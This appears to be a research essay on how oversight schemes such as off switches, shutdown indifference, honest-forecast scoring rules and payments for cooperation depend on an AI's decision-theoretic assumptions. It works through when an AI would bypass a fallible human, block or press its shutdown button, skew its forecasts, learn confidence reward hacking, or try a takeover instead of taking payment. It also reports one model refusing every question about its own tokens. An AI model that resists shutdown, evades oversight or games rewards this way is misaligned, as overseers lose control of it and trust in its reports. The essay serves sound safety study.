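To find out whether a model is exploitable, the tester can run the pumps in a single session with a simulated balance. The prompt should describe every possible offer in advance, because losing money to someone with more information does not show that the agent's preferences are faulty. The test has three parts, each in a separate copy of the session:

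- Baseline: the model chooses between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, with no earlier draw.
- Swap and return: the model starts with the $3,000 ticket and can pay $1 for each swap in the common-ratio pump.
- Cancelling: the model starts with the $4,000 gamble and can pay $1 before the draw to cancel the later offer of a sure $3,000.

The table shows what different choosers would do. A dash means that the chooser never receives the second offer.

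| Chooser | Baseline | Pays for first swap | Pays to swap back | Pays to cancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% discount, working forward, no foresight | $3,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10% discount, working forward, with foresight | $3,000 | No | – | Yes |
| 10% discount, working forward, keeps to its plan | $3,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 10% discount, working backward | $3,000 | No | – | No |
| Expected utility with u(x) = √x | $3,000 | No | – | No |
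| Expected-value maximiser | Gamble | Yes | No | No |

A resolute chooser and an expected-value maximiser respond to the offers the same way, so only the baseline separates them. The chooser that works backward looks just like the risk-averse expected-utility maximiser, and the tester needs the long-odds question to tell them apart. A model that passes all the pumps may still violate expected utility.

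The tester should repeat each part many times and also try fees above $1, since a noisy model may pay a small fee by accident. A model with a systematic preference will keep paying until the fee reaches a threshold. Repeating the test with prizes that have no dollar value would show whether the model avoids the money pump only when it can calculate with dollar amounts.

### What each side can claim

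Supporters of the coherence argument are right that some violations can lose an agent money. This can happen even with perfect foresight if the agent reverses its preference after the first draw and chooses step by step. Supporters can also reasonably expect developers to prevent such losses in agents that handle money. But this does not imply that an advanced AI system will have a single utility function covering everything it does. Outside tasks where models can calculate, the language model results do not yet show movement towards such a function.

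Critics can cite coherent ways to avoid a certain loss without maximising expected utility, including resolute choice, Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences and infra-Bayesianism. But it would be a mistake to treat the violations found in language models as examples of these. A model that changes its answer when the options swap places is not keeping to a plan, and GPT-4 explained one of its urn choices by confusing a known chance with a higher one. The two-ball urn would give better evidence because it distinguishes models that follow a maxmin rule from those that avoid all unknown odds.

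## Which oversight schemes depend on expected-utility behaviour

Several proposals for keeping AI systems under human control include a calculation of what the system will choose. The calculation usually treats the system as an expected-utility maximiser that assigns each event a single probability, and sometimes as risk-neutral. The proposal may fail if the system violates these assumptions, but some violations are harmless and a few help. This section covers off switches, designs that make a system neutral about shutdown, payments for honest forecasts and payments for cooperation. Figures without a named source are illustrative calculations, not published results.

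### Deferring to a human with an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the human knows which. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and the human never makes a mistake, the result is 10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so the expected value is 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

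Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human to decide whether it should act, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They assumed that the robot maximises expected utility, but the first result needs a much weaker assumption. The human would allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting has the same value as acting in the first case and as switching off in the second. Since waiting is never the worse choice, any robot that respects dominance can accept it, including one that violates independence or has no single probability for the action being good.

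The assumption matters more when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is better than acting if e is below 0.4. Suppose the robot knows only that e is between 0 and 0.5. A subjective expected-utility robot whose average estimate is 0.25 values waiting at 3.5, so it waits. A maxmin robot considers the worst case, e = 0.5, in which waiting is worth only 1, so it bypasses the human.

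Ambiguity aversion does not always have this effect. The table shows a maxmin robot's lowest expected value for each option, depending on which probabilities are uncertain. The chance that the action is good is either known to be 0.6 or known only to be between 0.4 and 0.8, and the error rate is either known to be 0.25 or known only to be between 0 and 0.5.

| What the robot is unsure about | Acting | Waiting | Switching off | Maxmin choice |
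| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The human's error rate | 2 | 1 | 0 | Acts |
| The chance that the action is good | −2 | 1.5 | 0 | Waits |
| Both | −2 | −1 | 0 | Switches itself off |

A subjective expected-utility robot with average estimates of 0.6 and 0.25 waits in all three cases. The maxmin robot is dangerous only when it is more confident in its own plan than in the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest studying robots whose behaviour is robust to a class of human policies. Maxmin choice over e is one way to build such a robot, but the first row shows that this robustness can make it less willing to wait.

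They also calculated how much the robot gains by waiting when its belief about the action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that chance rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The gain is large when the robot is unsure of the action's value and the human's answers depend strongly on that value. A designer could make the robot wait more often by exaggerating its uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reduces how useful the robot can be.

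Failing to reduce compound lotteries matters less here. Waiting for a fallible human is a two-stage lottery, because the robot doesn't know whether the action is good or whether the human will judge it correctly. If the chooser from earlier sections that discounts uncertain chances by 10% multiplies the probabilities of the two stages first, it waits when e is below 0.4. If it works backward from the second stage instead, that limit falls only to about 0.38.

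Later versions of the game keep the single probability measure. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot has a subjective probability distribution over the action's utility. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even such a robot may avoid shutdown with a rational human who shares its payoffs, if the players see only part of the situation. Expected-utility behaviour therefore does not guarantee deference.

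A tester can measure how a model treats a fallible overseer with two bets, one that pays $100 if a human reviewer gets the next case wrong and one that pays $100 if the reviewer gets it right. For each bet, the tester finds the known chance of winning $100 that the model values equally. For a subjective expected-utility agent with an average e of 0.25, these chances are 25% and 75%, which add up to 100%. For the maxmin robot with e between 0 and 0.5, they are 0% and 50%. A total well below 100% would be a warning that the model may bypass an overseer whose error rate is unknown. Nobody appears to have run this test on a language model.

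### Making shutdown a matter of indifference

*Human Control* (2023) defines a shutdown problem as one in which the AI system makes two decisions. The system makes the first before the human decides whether to give a shutdown instruction, so it may be able to influence the instruction. It makes the second afterwards, when it can obey or refuse. A safe design has to work for both decisions.

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which he analysed with Nate Soares and colleagues in the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. The designer adds a term to the agent's utility function that compensates the agent if someone presses the shutdown button. This makes the expected utility of shutting down equal to that of carrying on, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the button or pressing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Any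 small benefit from disabling it could therefore change the agent's choice.

The design depends on independence. If an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between two outcomes, it is also indifferent to how likely each is, but other choosers may not be. Suppose the chooser with the 10% discount has a 50% chance of earning $200 if it carries on. It values this at $90, so the designer compensates it with a sure $90 if someone presses the button. This makes it indifferent between a certain press and no press.

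If there is a 50% chance of a press, this chooser faces a 50% chance of $90, a 25% chance of $200 and a 25% chance of nothing. When it multiplies the stages first, it values this at:

0.45 × $90 + 0.225 × $200 = $85.50

The agent would therefore pay up to $4.50 to settle in advance whether the button is pressed, either by disabling it or by making sure that someone presses it. If the agent works backward instead, it values both branches at $90 and is indifferent between them. Utility indifference thus requires compound independence but not reduction. Comparing a model's answers to the two-stage and certainty questions tests whether it satisfies compound independence.

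The designer and the agent must also agree about probabilities. Suppose the chance of earning $200 is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A designer who uses 50% will set the compensation at $100, but a risk-neutral maxmin agent values carrying on at only $80, so it has a reason to press its own shutdown button. If the designer sets the compensation too low, the agent has a reason to block the button instead.

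Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, takes a different approach by giving up complete preferences. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down, so an agent of this kind has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. The following example shows why this could stop it from interfering with the button:

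| | Chance of early shutdown | Earnings if early | Earnings if late | Expected earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 50% | $10 | $40 | $25 |
| Pay $2 to block the button | 10% | $8 | $38 | $35 |

An expected-value maximiser blocks the button because doing so makes the more profitable late shutdown more likely. A POST agent only compares outcomes in which shutdown happens at the same time. Blocking the button costs it $2 whether shutdown is early or late, so it doesn't block the button.

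Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability of each trajectory length. The proposal therefore drops completeness but still relies on expected utility for the agent's other choices. An agent that violates independence among trajectories of the same length may be less useful or harder to predict, but in the example it would still leave the button alone as long as it respected dominance. A systematic preference for late shutdowns would be more serious because it could give the agent a reason to pay the $2.

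The test for incomplete preferences from the last section can detect this. If a small bonus for shutting down early or late consistently changes the model's choice, the model is probably comparing trajectories of different lengths.

The argument that ordinary agents will resist shutdown also depends on assumptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines Thornley's earlier results, which assume that agents' preferences are transitive and do not depend on the menu of options. The results also assume that agents plan by working backward from later choices, do not care about manipulating the shutdown button for its own sake, and satisfy a limited form of independence, under which moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference. An agent that keeps to a plan made in advance may violate the planning assumption. It might still resist shutdown, but these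 results would no longer show that it will.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which an AI system assists a human and can defer to them. It requires the system's preferences about shutdown to be independent of those about everything else. Non-Archimedean utilities violate continuity because they allow one goal to matter more than any amount of another. An agent with such utilities could refuse to accept even a tiny chance of disobeying a shutdown instruction in return for any improvement in its work. As with any violation of continuity, no finite set of choices can establish that a model has such a preference.

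### Getting honest forecasts

An overseer may need to know the probability an AI system assigns to a program being safe or an answer being correct. Scoring rules reward forecasts so that honest reporting should be the forecaster's best strategy. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports probability q receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

If the forecaster's own probability is p, the expected score is highest when the reported probability q equals p. With p = 0.6, the expected score is 0.76 for reporting 0.6, 0.75 for reporting 0.5, and 0.60 for reporting 1. A subjective expected-utility agent therefore reports 0.6 if its utility is proportional to the score.

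A maxmin forecaster who thinks the probability is between 0.4 and 0.8 reports 0.5. That report guarantees a score of 0.75 whatever happens. If it reported 0.6, its expected score could be as low as 0.72, because the probability might be only 0.4. In general, a maxmin forecaster reports the point in its range closest to 0.5.

A maxmin forecaster's reports can mislead an overseer in either direction. Suppose the overseer cancels a launch if the reported risk is above 70%. A maxmin forecaster who thinks the risk is between 55% and 95% reports 55%, so the launch goes ahead. If the range is 5% to 45%, it reports 45%, which makes a possibly small risk look large. The overseer also can't distinguish a forecaster who is confident that the probability is 50% from one who has no idea.

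Attitudes to risk cause a smaller problem. *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) points out that scoring rules, as normally used, are valid only for expected-value maximisers, and shows how to extend them to other theories of choice. Earlier, *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) presented a way to correct reports for risk attitudes and distorted probabilities.

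Sandroni and Shmaya describe another solution. The forecaster can win one of two money prizes, and a higher score raises the chance of winning the larger one. Suppose the forecaster believes the event has a 60% chance and reports 0.6. It has an 84% chance of the larger prize if the event happens and a 64% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 64% = 76%, and no other report gives a higher chance. The shape of the forecaster's utility function doesn't matter because only two prizes are possible.

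This payment is a compound lottery, so the solution seems to rely on the forecaster reducing it. The table compares the two ways of paying, assuming a perfect score earns $100 when payment is in money. The first four forecasters believe the probability is 0.6.

| Forecaster | Report when paid in money | Report when paid in chances of a prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected-value maximiser | 0.60 | 0.60 |
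| Expected utility with u(x) = √x | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 10% discount, working forward | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 10% discount, working backward | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Maxmin, with a range from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Rewarding the forecaster with chances at a prize corrects for risk aversion, and also for distorted probabilities if the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the stages before distorting them. Neither this nor asking for reports about events with known probabilities solves the problem of ambiguity. If a model reports 0.54 for a known 60% chance, the overseer can learn to read 0.54 as 0.60. But the maxmin forecaster uses a single probability for a known chance instead of a range, so it reports 0.60, and the overseer learns nothing about how it will treat an unknown chance.

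Another option is to ask the forecaster for the whole range. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, explain that the forecaster may then be unable to say which of two reports is better, because the first has the higher expected score at one end of the range and the second does at the other. Earlier researchers had proved that, for this reason, no ordinary scoring rule always rewards an honest range most.

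Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by having the person who uses the forecast tell the forecaster how likely they are to use each method of dealing with the range, such as averaging the probabilities or assuming the worst. The user doesn't reveal which method they will use, so the forecaster can't tailor its report to it. With a suitable random scoring rule, reporting the honest range then gives the best expected score. This result may depend on how the forecaster treats compound lotteries, because one draw selects the method and a second event determines the score.

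Developers also use scoring rules to train language models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) contrasts these rules with the usual reward for reasoning models, which depends only on whether the answer is correct and ignores the model's confidence. Training changes the model in ways that raise its average reward, so a model can learn to report accurate frequencies even if its own choices violate expected utility. The table above applies instead when a model chooses its report to earn a score, as it might if an overseer offered payment for good forecasts.

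Training can reward a model for misreporting its confidence, even if the model is a perfect expected-value maximiser. Suppose a developer uses the quadratic score plus, for each correct answer, a bonus equal to the model's stated confidence. The best report is then 1.5 times the true probability, up to a maximum of 1, so a model with a 60% chance of being correct should report 90%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards in which the bonus for correctness can vary with confidence, and finds "confidence reward hacking" in practical datasets.

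### Paying AI systems to cooperate

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources. A misaligned system, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could then accept a small payment to cooperate. A risk-neutral system with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment, while a sufficiently risk-averse one would prefer a good chance of a small payment to attempting a takeover.

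The proposed utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the system's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much it already owns. For wealth w in dollars, their main example is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This utility never exceeds 1, however rich the system becomes. A 50% chance of taking over is therefore worth at most 0.5. Suppose the system thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). By Forethought's calculation, cooperation is worth more than rebellion once the payment reaches about $394. That equals about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments at 10% a year.

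The price depends heavily on how much the system trusts that it will be paid. About $180 is enough if it thinks it has a 60% chance of receiving the money, but no amount is enough if it thinks payment is less likely than a successful takeover. Forethought accepts that deals would probably not work with a system that is almost certain its takeover would succeed, but expects less powerful systems to come first. Those weaker systems could help by revealing their misalignment or doing safety research.

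More risk aversion is not always better. Forethought compares a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating with a 99% chance of $10 for stealing. A system with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 would cooperate, but it would steal if the coefficient were about 0.073 or higher.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues cite ten works from 2024 to 2026 about making deals with AI systems. Forethought discusses ways to make such offers credible, including honesty policies at AI companies, charitable trusts with a legal duty to pay, and rights for AI systems to own property and sign contracts. It also recommends paying the systems during training and deployment to build a track record.

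The proposal does not require perfect expected-utility behaviour. Forethought expects real systems to be inconsistent and argues that a general tendency to prefer modest, likely payments would be enough. It also argues that constant absolute risk aversion would be stable on reflection, because it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and so avoids the usual money pumps. However, satisfying the axioms does not guarantee that an agent will accept a modest payment, because an expected-value maximiser also satisfies them and would demand half the universe.

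Ambiguity aversion could make a system more or less likely to cooperate, depending on what it is unsure about. Suppose its chance of taking over is exactly 50%, but its chance of receiving payment could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. A subjective expected-utility agent that estimates a 60% chance of payment would cooperate for about $180, while a maxmin agent would reject any offer because the chance might be only 30%. If instead the chance of payment is exactly 51% but the chance of taking over is between 10% and 90%, the maxmin agent would cooperate for about $22. Developers would therefore want to make their promises as clear as possible without helping the system estimate its chances of taking over.

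### Experiments on training risk aversion

Developers can safely train a system only on small gambles, so the proposal depends on risk aversion carrying over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested this with Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model chose the cooperative option in 2.45% of questions with astronomically high stakes. After training on low stakes, it did so in 46% to 67% of them, depending on the training method, so even the best method left about a third of the choices unsafe.

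*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tried a less direct method. The researchers wrote "constitutions" that describe an agent with Forethought's utility function, in statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They gave one copy of a model a constitution in its prompt, then trained a second copy to respond like the first without seeing the constitution. They did this with twelve constitutions on two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The training questions covered decisions under uncertainty but excluded choices between two options with stated probabilities.

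Models trained with the new method were competitive with models trained on the benchmark itself. The researchers then changed the format, for example by replacing probabilities with words or by having the model act through a tool. The best version of each Qwen model made the risk-averse choice in 90% to 95% of these questions, against 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark format. This comparison somewhat favours the new method because its figures come from the best of twelve versions. On Gemma, the benchmark-trained models did as well or better.

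A high score on these questions doesn't necessarily show that a model has the intended utility function. In the published example, the model has $70,000 and chooses between a gamble with a 14% chance of losing it all and one with a 22% chance of losing it all but a much larger possible gain. At these amounts, the target utility is almost exactly 1 for any gain and 0 for losing everything, so the correct answer is the option with the smaller chance of ruin. A model can find it by comparing only those two chances, much as an expected-value calculator passes the classic Allais questions.

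Gambles close to the target agent's indifference point are a better test. For example, that agent prefers a 50% chance of $100 to a sure $37, but prefers a sure $39 to the gamble. On such gambles, the trained version of Gemma-4-31B was too cautious on every question, which suggests that it had learned to avoid risk rather than the intended degree of risk aversion. It might then prefer stealing a small amount to cooperating.

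As a side effect, the training made all four models favour immediate rewards more, although their general-knowledge scores changed little. Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences are coherent enough for developers to buy their cooperation.

### Whether certainty equivalents are stable enough

To set a price, a developer has to know what the system will accept. Mikaelson and colleagues tested how stable certainty equivalents are in ordinary released models. They used a 50% chance of 20 tokens and changed details that shouldn't matter, with 37 rewordings and 31 extra sentences, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent moved, in tokens. The first two columns leave out the most extreme fifth of the variants.

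| Model | Rewording | Extra sentence | Order of options | Amounts shown together or separately | Answer format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |

These figures measure variation, so Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although the paper describes it as the most stable. The others are almost perfectly stable, probably because they calculate the expected value and get the same answer each time. Their stability is of little use for deals, because a risk-neutral system is the most expensive to pay.

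Risk aversion is stable in some settings. Mikaelson and colleagues compared stories that stated the consequence of a bad outcome, such as a bridge closing, with stories that left the model to decide how much a bad outcome mattered. The certainty equivalent moved by 0.01 to 0.06 of the distance between the gamble's two prizes in the first kind of story, and by 0.15 to 0.24 in the second. An offer to an AI system should therefore probably spell out what each outcome would mean for it.

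Several models also valued gambles more cautiously when the number of tokens determined how much computing power an AI system would receive, or how strongly developers would steer its later behaviour. Claude Opus 5 reacted to both consequences, while GPT-5.6 Sol reacted to neither. The prompts described hypothetical rewards, so the models may respond differently to real ones.

The size of the stakes causes the largest problem. Under constant absolute risk aversion, one coefficient should explain a model's choices at every scale. Claude Sonnet 5 does not fit this, because it gave up a larger share of the expected value for certainty as the stakes grew. The table shows the coefficients implied by its choices at the lowest and highest stakes. For each coefficient, it also shows the payment needed to outweigh a 50% chance of taking over if the model thought it had a 51% chance of receiving the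 money.

| Average value of the gamble | Share given up | Implied coefficient per dollar | Payment needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 10% | 0.082 | $48 |
| $10 million | 24% | 0.00000023 | $17 million |

The payments differ by a factor of more than 300,000. Forethought recommends paying up to thousands of times the minimum to allow for errors, but even that would not cover this gap. An agent with a constant coefficient of 0.082 would value the $10 million gamble at barely more than its worst prize of $5 million, while Claude Sonnet 5 valued it far higher. Claude Sonnet 5's choices may still fit expected utility with a different utility function, but a developer could not use gambles over ordinary amounts of money to find out how that function behaves at the scale of a takeover.

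Refusals would also make it hard to set a price. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question about its own tokens, even when the tokens had no consequences, and 69% of questions about tokens for a human. When a model does answer, the developer should infer the price from its choices, because models often put a higher price on the bet they turn down than on the one they choose.

I would not rely on the certainty equivalents of current models to set a payment that has to prevent a rebellion. Training could make them more stable, but a convincing test would have to include gambles near the indifference point at many scales. It should also compare known chances of payment with promises that give no probability.

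The table summarises what each scheme assumes and how well current evidence supports it.

| Scheme | Main assumption | Relevant test | Present evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch with a faultless human | The agent respects dominance | A lottery against one that dominates it | Recent models usually pass, at least on easy questions |
| Off switch with a fallible human | The agent has one probability for the human's errors | Known chances that match bets on the reviewer being right and wrong | No direct test; several small open models avoided unknown odds in early 2026, but tie-breaking could explain this |
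| Utility indifference | Compound independence, and agreement with the designer about probabilities | The two-stage question against the certainty question | Only GPT-3 in 2022, which failed |
| Thornley's POST proposal | No preference between early and late shutdown, and expected utility otherwise | Early and late shutdowns, with money gradually added to one | Standard forced-choice tests cannot show whether a model fits |
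| Forecasts with payment in money | Risk neutrality and one probability | Reports about known chances, and bets on both sides of an unknown event | Many 2026 models are close to risk-neutral in simple gambles; nobody appears to have measured ambiguity aversion in frontier models |
| Forecasts with payment in chances of a prize | Reduction and one probability | The two-stage question against the long-odds question, and bets on both sides of an unknown event | Only GPT-3 for reduction, which failed |
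| Payments for cooperation | Enough risk aversion at every scale, and more trust in payment than in a takeover | Certainty equivalents at many scales, in different wordings and with unclear promises | Training raised Qwen3-8B's rate of cooperation to at most 67% at extreme stakes; the risk aversion of ordinary models varies with stakes and context |
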